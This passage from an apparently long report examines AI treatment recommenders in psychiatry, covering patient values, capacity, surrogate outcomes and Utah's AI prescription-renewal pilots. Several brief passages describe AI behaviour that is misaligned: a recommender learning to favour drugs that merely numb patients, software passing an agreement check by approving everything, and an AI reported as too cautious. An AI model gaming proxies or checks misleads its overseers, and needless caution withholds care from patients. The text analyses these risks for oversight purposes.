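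Cut-offs can also hide value judgements. Suppose software recommends changing antidepressants whenever the chance of responding to the current one is below 25%. A patient has a 20% chance of responding if she continues and a 30% chance if she switches. Whether those ten points are worth two weeks of withdrawal symptoms depends on how much she dreads withdrawal and staying ill. The software could show her both percentages, or include questions beforehand about her attitude to such risks. It would still need a default for people with no clear preference, and the wording of the questions could influence the answers.

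Asking patients about their values may not be enough. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has months to live and wants to see her granddaughter born in six months. An algorithm built to maximise quality-adjusted life years (years of life, with years in poor health counting for less) recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, without giving reasons. It may not have accounted for her goal, or it may have estimated that chemotherapy wouldn't keep her alive long enough. Her doctor can't tell which, and so can't decide whether to follow the recommendation just by knowing what the algorithm maximises.

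Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that software could account for every such milestone. They argue that patients are entitled to understand why a treatment fits their values. A doctor who says "trust me, I know what you care about" may be right about the patient's values, but he is still making the decision for her.

A weighted sum can provide some of this understanding, even if nobody can fully explain the predictions that go into it. The teacher's doctor could run PETRUSHKA twice, first with weight gain as the teacher's main worry and then with nausea, so that she could see how the ranking changes.

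Health services could also examine a tool's values before they buy it. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label reporting how a system handles test cases that involve value judgements. The label might show, for example, that the system's choices are closer to most insurers' choices than to most patients'. That would help a hospital choose a tool, but it wouldn't protect a patient who disagrees with the majority.

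### What people with psychosis want from a drug

The Personal Antipsychotic Choice Index, a Dutch website, shows that value-flexible ranking is feasible in psychiatry, even without machine learning. Users enter the benefits they want and the side effects they would accept, and the site ranks antipsychotics to match, using a review of published evidence. *Antipsychotic Medication Preferences* (Wezenberg, Bouws and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 8,743 users who reported at least one psychotic episode.

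About 75% of respondents rated relief of psychotic symptoms as important or very important, and 62% considered improvement in cognitive problems important. Movement problems were unacceptable to 73% and weight gain to 68%. These figures come from people who chose to use a website, and the questionnaire had no questions about work or personal recovery.

Lists of wishes don't show what people would give up to get them. Doane, Boeri and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for attributes of oral antipsychotic treatments*, asked 144 Americans with schizophrenia and 152 with bipolar disorder to choose repeatedly between two imaginary drugs. The drugs differed in symptom relief, weight gain, sexual problems, sedation and restlessness. A statistical model used the choices to estimate the utility of each feature, meaning how much it counted. The researchers could then calculate:

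acceptable weight gain = utility of the symptom improvement ÷ utility lost per pound gained

If an improvement adds 1.5 to a treatment's value and gaining four pounds subtracts 0.5, or 0.125 per pound, the largest acceptable gain is 12 pounds. On average, respondents with schizophrenia would accept gaining 9.8 pounds (4.4 kg) to have their symptoms fall from severe to mild instead of only to moderate.

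An average can't show what any one person would accept. Doane and colleagues also excluded anyone who had a legal guardian or had been in hospital for psychosis in the previous three months, so the study leaves out many of the people most likely to face compulsory treatment. The lead author worked for Alkermes, a drug company.

Some people value an experience that a scale would count as a symptom. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, retell the story of Holly, who heard voices that she found positive and meaningful. Her psychiatrist sent her for brain tests and told her she was hallucinating. If an antipsychotic silenced the voices but left her sleepy and heavier, her symptom score would improve, yet she might feel worse off overall. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* warns that misunderstanding such experiences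 can make patients less willing to engage in treatment. Other people hear voices that order them to hurt themselves, so a clinician has to find out what the experience is like before deciding how much to worry.

### When illness or treatment changes what someone wants

Value-flexible software accepts patients' answers as given, which is risky if the illness has influenced those answers. In her worst week, the teacher might say she doesn't care about side effects, work or getting better. The software could then put a drug that causes a lot of weight gain at the top of her list, and she would mind the weight gain once her mood lifted.

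Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, describe an argument that a depressed person may understand a risk and still not care what happens to her. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* asks whether deep feelings of worthlessness should ever count as a legitimate reason to refuse life-saving treatment. But a bleak outlook isn't always a symptom, and the psychiatrists in *Difficult Capacity Cases* found it hard to tell when it was. They discuss patients such as an older person with chronic kidney disease who wants to stop dialysis, where the wish could be caused by depression or be an understandable response to a hard life.

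Treatment can change values too. The clearest debate is about psychotherapy combined with psychedelic drugs, which may alter a person's values and personality. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* argues that consenting to it always involves a leap of faith, because patients can't know who they will be afterwards. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* replies that patients know they want to escape their present state, and that this is enough if the treatment's likely benefits justify its risks. This is a good answer for someone desperate to be rid of depression, but it doesn't help someone like Holly, who values part of what treatment would take away.

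Emotional blunting raises the same difficulty with ordinary antidepressants. Suppose a painter says before treatment that she would rather be sad than numb, but after three months on a drug says that she feels very little and doesn't mind. If only her later judgement counts, a drug that stops patients minding how they feel will always be judged a success, and a recommender trained on patients' satisfaction after treatment could learn to favour it. But using only patients' earlier judgements would mean counting treatment as a failure for a man who thought he deserved to suffer, took the tablets reluctantly and is now glad he did.

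The views a person expressed when well can help settle such cases. Someone with recurrent depression could write down between episodes which side effects she would accept and what she would most want to protect. Her clinician could compare this with what she says before and after treatment, and discuss any large change with her. But such statements help only if clinicians read them and act on them. Slack and Barclay cite research in which some patients said staff had ignored their advance directives.

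### What capacity requires

A clinician can't dismiss a patient's choice just because depression may have influenced it. The usual question is whether she has decision-making capacity. An influential model that Hindmarch and colleagues describe requires her to be able to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her own situation, and reason with it to compare her options. If the teacher could explain that most people improve with treatment but was certain that nothing could help her, she would understand the information without appreciating it.

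Most depressed patients in the reviewed studies scored well on these abilities. Appreciation was most often impaired, in 12% of 92 inpatients in one study, compared with 8% for reasoning and 5% for understanding. Estimates of how many patients lack capacity vary widely. Clinicians using a structured assessment judged that 31% of 67 inpatients with depression lacked the capacity to decide about treatment. In another study, physicians using unstructured judgement reached that conclusion for only one of 35. Both groups were in hospital, so an outpatient like the teacher is more likely to have capacity. Patients can also regain capacity as they recover, which is a reason to postpone decisions that can wait.

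Refusing good advice doesn't prove that a patient lacks capacity. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on this in *Starson c. Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson, a physicist diagnosed with bipolar disorder, had been detained after making death threats. He refused medication because earlier drugs had dulled his mind. An Ontario board decided he lacked capacity, but the courts disagreed. According to the law firm Harper Grey, the Supreme Court's majority found that the board had misapplied the legal test and let its own view of his best interests influence its decision. The test, as quoted in OJEN's *Top Five 2003*, is whether a patient shows "an inability to appreciate" a treatment's risks and benefits.

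The case also shows the downside of respecting a refusal, since by May 2005 Starson had spent nearly seven years in psychiatric hospitals without treatment. People can reasonably disagree about whether the law struck the right balance, but the distinction between whether a treatment would be good for a patient and whether she is capable of deciding about it matters for recommenders. A drug's high ranking is, at best, evidence that it would be good for her. A board that treated her refusal of the top-ranked drug as a sign of incapacity would repeat the Ontario board's mistake.

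### What a patient needs to know

Ethicists had not agreed by 2020 on whether doctors must tell patients when they use an opaque AI system, according to *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. The case for telling them is strong when the system recommends a treatment, because a patient who doesn't know about the system can't ask whose priorities it reflects. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, argue that a clinician should explain how researchers evaluated the model and how she is using its prediction, but needn't explain its inner workings. A clinician using PETRUSHKA could cover the main points in a few minutes.

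| What to explain | What the clinician could tell the teacher |
|---|---|
| That she is using AI | A program has compared antidepressants using other patients' records and the results of trials |
| What it was built to improve | It combines depression scores at eight weeks, staying on the drug and side effects, and doesn't predict a return to work |
| How uncertain it is | In a trial, 17% of patients stopped their first drug within eight weeks with the program and 27% without it, but assessors who didn't know who had used it found no clear difference in depression |
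| What the alternatives are | They can choose a drug without the program, or consider talking therapy, and she can refuse the program without losing her care |

The trial figures describe groups, so the clinician should add that the predictions for the teacher are less certain. The clinician should also give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the ranking.

Professionals may not think of some parts of shared decision-making when they imagine using AI. In *Healthcare Professionals' perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health*, Auf, Nygren and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 15 Swedish psychologists, nurses, welfare officers and social workers who worked with 18- to 30-year-olds outside specialist psychiatry. The researchers compared the interviews with a list of 23 elements of shared decision-making. Fifteen came up, including only four of the nine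 listed as essential: explaining the problem, the patient's values, the professional's recommendation and follow-up. No one mentioned using AI to present options or check a patient's understanding. The interviewers hadn't asked about shared decisions directly, so these omissions don't prove that professionals consider those steps unimportant.

Participants hoped that AI could replace rigid forms with open questions, such as what help a patient wants. A nurse warned that patients sometimes hint at suicidal thoughts rather than state them, and that software that analyzes only the text could miss the hint. Others feared that AI would stereotype young people by their background, or that patients would wait passively for the system to contact them. Auf and colleagues did not interview any young adults, and they conducted the interviews between October 2020 and February 2023, when few clinicians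 had used a modern chatbot.

### When a score contradicts the patient

People often don't believe psychiatric patients. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little weight. Slack and Barclay give the example of a young man in a Munich hospital who said, correctly, that he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist took this as a delusion.

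Software could make such disbelief look scientific. In one of McCradden and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a man shares a news story after a bad day and jokes about jumping off his balcony, and an app alerts his psychiatrist. He says he isn't suicidal, but the psychiatrist applies for a compulsory evaluation. In another, a patient asks for urgent help with suicidal thoughts, and the emergency department sends her back to her outpatient clinic because a model has rated her risk as low.

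Patients can't easily correct such errors if clinicians treat a denial as a further symptom. Slack and Barclay cite a study in which phone data flagged 89% of relapses in schizophrenia (its sensitivity) but also raised a false alarm in 25% of cases without one (a specificity of 75%). If 5 patients in 100 were about to relapse, this method would flag about 4 of them, along with about 24 of the other 95. About five in six of the people flagged would therefore be right to deny that they were about to relapse, and a clinician who attributed their denials to a lack of insight would usually be wrong.

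Monitoring data can correct a patient's account or support it. A man in a manic episode may insist he has never felt better while his phone shows that he has barely slept for a week. Another patient's data may show that she has slept 14 hours a day since starting a drug whose side effects staff had dismissed. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, suggest that doctors should believe what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to. Slack and Barclay add that a result from digital monitoring should at most start a conversation and should never by itself justify detention or compulsory treatment.

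Even when the law allows compulsory treatment, the patient's preferences can guide the choice of drug. Someone who refuses haloperidol because it made her stiff might accept another antipsychotic, and a tool like the Dutch index could help her and her psychiatrist find one.

Compulsory treatment makes the usual proxy outcomes less reliable. Staying on a drug usually suggests a patient can tolerate it, but under a treatment order she may stay on a drug she hates. Crichton, Carel and Kidd note that experienced patients become reluctant to mention psychotic symptoms, because doing so can lead to detention and forced medication. Their records may then show improvement when they have only stopped talking about their symptoms. A recommender trained on these records could favour drugs that patients merely endured. The trials of PETRUSHKA and Aifred's system recruited volunteers, so they provide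 no direct evidence about people treated against their will.

### Privacy

Patients may also hold back if they don't know who will see their answers. Dominic Sisti of Penn Medicine warns in HCPLive's *AI in Psychiatry Raises Ethics Questions With Dominic Sisti, PhD* (2026) that personal details typed into consumer chatbots are not really secure and that the chats "can be discovered". He considers tools that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, somewhat safer. If the teacher asks a general chatbot about antidepressants, she may give it details she hasn't told her employer.

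Using patients' data to train a tool raises a separate question of consent. The Dutch website told its users that it would store their answers anonymously, and Wezenberg and colleagues analysed them without asking each person for consent. This seems reasonable for ratings of dry mouth and weight gain with no names attached. Clinical notes are harder to make anonymous. Even with her name removed, the teacher's notes might mention her school, her months off work and the motorbike she bought at university, which could be enough for a colleague to recognise her.

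Asking every patient for permission also has drawbacks. PETRUSHKA's developers used the records of 187,757 patients, and contacting them all would have been a huge task. If people with the most stigmatised conditions refused most often, the tool would probably work worst for them. But a clinic can let each patient decide separately whether it may use her data to advise her and whether developers may use it for training. If she refuses to let developers use it, she should still be able to get the advice. Developers can also collect less data. The Aifred model needs 25 facts about a patient, which don't include her location or messages.

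## Testing, authorising and monitoring a recommender

Researchers can test a psychiatric recommender even though they can't measure suffering directly, but they have to compare the score it was built to improve with other evidence about patients' lives.

### Does a better score mean a better outcome?

In trials, researchers call a proxy outcome a surrogate endpoint. To validate one, they have to show that treatments that improve it also improve the real outcome. A strong link between the two in individual patients isn't enough. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs such as flecainide to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested flecainide and a similar drug against placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients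 on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

A milder version of this could happen in depression. Suppose an ordinary drug brings 30 patients in 100 to remission. Half of them return to work within six months, as do 20% of the other 70, for a total of 15 + 14 = 29. A sedating drug brings 40 to remission, but ten of them reach it only because they sleep better, and two of those ten return to work. The other 30 in remission and the 60 not in remission return at the same rates as before, so the total is 15 + 2 + 12 = 29. On both drugs, patients in remission are at least twice as likely as the others to be working, but choosing the drug with the higher remission rate does not increase the number who return to work.

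In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test that would detect this. If a surrogate captures everything a treatment does for the real outcome, patients with the same surrogate result should do equally well whichever treatment they had. Here, 50% of patients in remission on the ordinary drug are working, compared with 42.5% of those in remission on the sedating drug, so remission fails the test.

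Few surrogates pass so strict a test, so researchers more often compare results across many randomised trials. For each trial they take the difference between treatments on the surrogate and the difference on the real outcome, and then fit a line:

difference in real outcome = a + b × difference in surrogate + error

Here are five invented trials, each comparing two treatments. The last two columns give alternative results for the same trials.

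| Trial | Advantage on the PHQ-9, in points | Extra patients per 100 back at work, if the PHQ-9 is a good surrogate | Extra patients per 100 back at work, if it is a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

With the good surrogate, b is 2.1, so each PHQ-9 point predicts about two more patients per hundred back at work, and the line accounts for 96% of the variation between trials. The poor surrogate has the same five work results in a different order, and the line accounts for only 11%. A developer with the poor surrogate's results would have little reason to think a drug with a better PHQ-9 score would get the teacher back to her classroom.

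Real trials don't yet provide enough data for this in depression, since only about 4% of recent ones used the Sheehan scale of functioning. A surrogate that works for drug trials might also fail once a recommender uses it to choose treatments, because of Goodhart's law, so a recommender's trial has to measure the real outcome too. In PETRUSHKA's trial, more patients stayed on their first drug, but symptoms at week 8 did not clearly differ between the groups. This is a reason for caution about using eight-week continuation as a surrogate for recovery.

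### Measures the tool was not trained on

Developers can learn a lot by testing a recommender on outcomes not used in its training. If software trained on PHQ-9 scores improves them by 3 points, but interviewers who don't know which patients used it see no change, the gain may be specific to the questionnaire. If patients also work more days and see more of their friends, the gain is much more convincing.

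Contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' 2025 publication disagree about which outcome should come first. Nicholas Jacobson would usually choose symptoms, because most people seek care to relieve them, but thinks adherence may suit AI that supports another treatment, such as medication. Arthur Kleinman objects that adherence does not measure whether care works and should not replace symptoms or well-being. Kleinman's argument is stronger for a tool that chooses drugs, since a patient can take a drug as prescribed and not benefit. Robert Levenson would start with what the treatment is meant to change, and add measures of well-being or relationships for people who sought help with those. He also warns that people can enjoy using a therapy bot without getting better.

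Levenson's approach extends naturally to goals that patients name themselves. In goal attainment scaling, which researchers developed in the 1960s, the patient and an interviewer agree on a goal before treatment and describe five possible results, scored from −2 to +2. For the teacher, −2 might be "unable to enter the school", 0 "teaching two days a week" and +2 "teaching full time". The retired man's goal could be to see his grandchildren. People may set goals that are too easy, so researchers should record the goals before randomising anyone. Both groups will then have about the same mix of easy and hard goals.

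A trial of a recommender trained on eight-week PHQ-9 scores might use these measures:

| Outcome | How researchers would measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | An interviewer who doesn't know the patient's group | 8 weeks, 6 months, 12 months |
| Functioning | A functioning scale and days worked | 6 and 12 months |
| The patient's own goal | The five levels agreed beforehand | 6 and 12 months |
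| Harms | Direct questions about numbness, sex, weight, mania and suicidal thoughts | Every contact, and after stopping the drug |

Direct questions about harm matter because trials often do not monitor for it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a systematic review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored adverse events, though newer trials have begun to.

Longer follow-up would show whether early gains last, but it would cost more, partly because effects on functioning may be small and so take more patients to detect. If 50% of patients return to work with usual care and 55% do with the recommender, researchers need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. PETRUSHKA's trial had about 270 in each.

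Reliable results for each group also require many patients. If none of 30 Hispanic patients in a trial suffers serious harm, the true rate for this group could still be nearly 10%. Researchers can recruit more people from small groups, or combine trials that recorded ethnicity, age and diagnosis in the same way. Hank Greely says AI might greatly help adults with one disorder and be disastrous for adolescents with another. An average across all patients could hide both effects.

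The computer scientist Eric Horvitz recommends testing in stages, as drug companies do. Developers would first run small studies of feasibility and safety, then large trials against active treatments, and finally trials in ordinary clinics. Greely agrees that rigorous studies before sale would be ideal, but he thinks politicians are very unlikely to require them. Failing that, he would require clinicians who use AI to collect extensive data and share it with independent researchers. The researchers could then detect some problems, but without random assignment it would be hard to tell whether the AI had caused them.

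### Legion Health's agreement with Utah

Utah has chosen to authorise AI first and gather evidence while the AI is in use. In March 2026 the state signed an agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, that lets the clinic's AI renew some prescriptions. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain rules against the company, which must accept close monitoring in return. The Utah Department of Commerce calls this "regulatory mitigation" and stresses that it is not an endorsement.

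These are the main terms, as set out by the state and in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026):

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Drugs the AI may renew | Sertraline, fluoxetine, mirtazapine, bupropion and other common antidepressants, plus buspirone and hydroxyzine |
| Actions it may not take | Diagnosing, starting or switching drugs, changing doses |
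| Excluded drugs | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, hypnotics, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and anything that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring |
| Reasons to pass a request to a clinician | Signs of suicidality, self-harm or mania; pregnancy; severe side effects; worsening symptoms; a mismatch in identity or prescription; a request from the patient or pharmacist |
| First 250 requests | A physician reviews each one before it goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI in more than 98% |
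| Next 1,000 requests | Clinicians review them afterwards, and must agree in more than 99% |
| Monthly reports | Renewals accepted and refused, agreement rates, complaints and harm to patients |

After these 1,250 requests, the company moves to monthly random samples, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*.

The exclusions are sensible. Lithium can become toxic if its level in the blood rises, and no set of questions can replace a blood test. The triggers would also catch many of the dangers of antidepressants, if patients answer truthfully. But TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, which is far too long for someone who has just reported suicidal thoughts.

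Suppose the teacher has been taking mirtazapine for a year. She isn't suicidal or manic, and her symptoms are no worse than at the last renewal, but she has gained eight kilos and is still off work. Probably none of the triggers would apply to her, so the AI could renew the drug. A clinician with time to talk might ask whether it was still the right one.

Legion had not launched the pilot by early December. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company planned to start by the end of the year. *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform* (Pennic, 2026), published two days later, covered the same funding and the company's plans to reach more states. If the 12 months run from the date of signing, as they do in Utah's agreement with another company, only about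 three months remain. The state can grant up to two one-year extensions.

### What 98% agreement means

Agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests means that physicians can disagree with the AI at most four times. In the next stage, they can disagree at most nine times in 1,000. Software could meet these limits and still miss every patient who should not get a renewal. If physicians would approve 246 of the first 250 requests and refuse four, a program that approved everything would match their decisions 98.4% of the time and pass.

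Legion's screening questions make such an extreme failure unlikely, but the example shows why regulators need to know how many of the refusals the AI got right, as well as its overall agreement rate. Utah's contract with Doctronic, the first company it allowed to renew prescriptions by AI, calls for separate rates on acceptances and denials (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The state could also add invented patients to the queue, such as one who mentions sleeping three hours a night and feeling marvellous, and count how many the AI passes to a clinician.

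The AI could also pass the first 250 requests by luck. If physicians would disagree with it on 3% of requests in the long run, there would still be about a one in eight chance of four or fewer disagreements in that stage. The 1,000-request stage would probably reveal the higher rate, but by then patients receive their drugs before anyone has checked the AI's decisions.

Agreement also measures how closely the AI's recommendations match clinicians' decisions, not whether patients benefit. If physicians routinely renew antidepressants for people who have become emotionally numb, an AI that does the same will agree with them perfectly. When an AI instead detects the numbness and refers the patient, a busy physician may mark that as a disagreement. Reviewers who see the AI's answer before forming their own may also agree partly out of deference.

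Legion could measure benefit directly in a trial by randomly assigning eligible patients to renewal by the AI or by a clinician, then comparing missed doses, relapses, side effects, functioning and unnecessary prescriptions after six months. The AI might well do better on missed doses. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and people who run out of an antidepressant while waiting for an appointment can suffer withdrawal or relapse. Agreement rates don't measure whether faster renewals prevent this.

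The early stages can't rule out rare harms either. If none of the first 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be close to 1.2%. The calculation uses the chance of seeing no harm when each patient has a risk p:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%

If the risk of serious harm were 1.2%, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of 250 patients would be seriously harmed. The real risk is probably much lower, because these patients are stable on drugs they have already taken. But at 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm 1,200 people. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two stages were seriously harmed, the upper limit on the risk would fall to about 0.24%, or 240 people per 100,000.

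The upper limit on the harm rate is higher for any particular drug. Legion's list contains at least 13 drugs, so an even split would give each about 19 reviews before the AI began sending renewals directly. Zero harms in 19 reviews would be compatible with a harm rate of about 15%.

### The dispute over Doctronic

Doctronic's agreement covers nearly 200 drugs for conditions such as asthma and high blood pressure, and its service went live in Utah around the start of 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the system was running, asked the state on 20 April to suspend it immediately. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision in which a prescriber checks doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on a poor treatment for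 months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that patients still had to see a clinician regularly. In the second phase, clinicians would review renewals soon after they were issued, and in the third they would check random samples.

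This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because patients in the first phase had the protection the board wanted, but it is weaker against the board's main argument, about what happens once physicians stop reviewing every request. Regular appointments would help, but a problem that develops just after one could go unnoticed until the next. The board was also right to complain about being consulted late. The state now sends proposals to a working group of the medical board, and outside evaluators will vet new ones, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

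In May, the American consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for a suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026) also supported the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was following the process as designed and that physicians would stay involved throughout (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*).

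The early results are mildly reassuring about safety. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". However, an outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. That level of agreement is a reasonable standard for imitating physicians, but it can't reveal bad habits that physicians share.

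Utah acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, since it had left most measures of benefit for later phases. The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* reports that the state planned to look at timely refills, adherence, access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost. Apart from safety, none of these would show whether patients' health had improved.

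Utah has tightened its rule for when Doctronic can leave the first phase. Doctronic could originally apply after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. Now physicians must review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide.

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots for the programme, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One lets AI diagnose mild acne and choose a cream for it. This is closer to what a psychiatric recommender does than renewing a prescription, but a poor choice of acne cream does much less damage than a poor choice of antidepressant.

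### Monitoring after launch

A company can report only the harms it finds out about. Doctronic must tell the state about any bad outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient becomes manic and goes to a hospital unconnected with the company, the company may never find out. To find such cases, a company has to contact patients after each renewal, including those who don't request another one, or link its records to hospital data with patients' permission.

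Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, describes a much more thorough system in the American Academy's publication. A committee that included an outside physician met regularly to review safety events, and staff had to report serious ones within 24 hours. More than 1.5 million people used the chatbot, and the company detected no serious adverse events. With that many users, some must have been admitted to hospital or attempted suicide while using it, so the count of zero probably reflects what the company could detect and what it counted as a serious adverse event. Darcy also warns that safety work on this scale is slow and expensive, which may tempt other companies to act as if no regulations applied to them.

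Random checks need to be large enough to find the errors that matter. If a company makes an unsafe renewal in 1% of cases and auditors examine 50 random cases a month, they will see no unsafe renewals in about six months out of ten. They would learn more by also examining all the cases most likely to go wrong, such as those of patients who reported a new side effect. They should also sample small groups of patients at a higher rate than large ones.

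Updates are another reason to keep checking. If a company replaces its model in month five, its first 250 reviews apply to software that patients no longer use. Before release, the company could run the new version on stored cases, including every past error, and compare the answers. It could then have physicians review renewals in advance again until the new version passes the same test as the old one.

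A recommender that chooses drugs needs all of this, and its developers also have to track how patients do on each drug. If a tool leads to many prescriptions for mirtazapine, as PETRUSHKA did, a health service could record patients' body weight and functioning at a year and compare them with results in clinics that don't use the tool. The service should decide in advance what difference would lead it to change the tool's weights or switch it off.

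### American and European rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also give its recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for each one, rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

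A recommender that shows a psychiatrist three antidepressants, with reasons, could qualify. One that analyses brain scans could not, and neither could a chatbot that advises patients directly. The FDA's guidance asks developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it did in tests. It also asks them to point out missing information about the patient. The January 2026 revision relaxed the agency's position on software that gives only one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, which would rarely be true of a first antidepressant.

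The independent-review condition is good in principle, but developers can formally meet it without changing what clinicians do. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, explanations did not help clinicians reject wrong recommendations. The FDA could ask for evidence that typical users catch planted errors.

AI that renews prescriptions doesn't fit this exemption if no professional considers the recommendation before it takes effect. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah. The FDA could change its position under new leadership, because Utah can waive only its own rules. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that the FDA keeps its authority.

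Illinois, by contrast, restricts the use of AI in therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, conducting therapeutic conversations with clients, or producing treatment plans that a licensed professional has not reviewed and approved. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and, with consent, for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law covers therapy, and its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its effect on a psychiatrist who uses software to choose an antidepressant is unclear. A psychologist could use AI to draft the teacher's therapy plan, but would have to review and approve it.

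More states are passing such laws. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in 2026, out of more than 280 bills. Seven of those states set requirements for chatbots that the public uses. A company that operates nationally may therefore have to change what its software does from state to state.

In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is usually a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts it in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act of 2024 then treats it as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and design the software so that people can oversee it. The law specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

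Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review of 2025, gives August 2026 as the starting date of these duties for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for the last of them, which include medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Meanwhile, the device rules already require clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

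### Who is liable

Utah's agreements suspend some state enforcement but do not affect patients' right to sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can pay claims themselves, and they may not use their terms and conditions to disclaim responsibility for medical harm in general. Every prescription renewal carries the name of a licensed physician.

This gives an injured patient someone to sue, but it may put a physician's name on a decision she never saw. In the later phases, she approves the rules the AI follows rather than each request. If the AI fails to ask about mania, a court might blame her for accepting the rules, the company for writing the software, or both. The contract between the physician and the company should specify who pays damages.

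Proving that a recommendation caused harm is harder, because the teacher can't show how she would have done on the drug ranked second. A clear mistake, such as recommending a drug that is dangerous for her heart, would be much easier to prove than a slightly worse choice among reasonable antidepressants. Lawsuits will therefore do little to correct a tool that gives thousands of people slightly worse treatment, so regulators will have to look for this problem in the monitoring data.

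A new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier for European patients. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

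Such evidence exists only if someone records it. For each recommendation, a clinic should store the software version, the answers it received, the ranking it displayed, and what the clinician decided and why. If the teacher later asks how she came to take mirtazapine for a year, her clinic could tell her whether anyone knew she was afraid of gaining weight.
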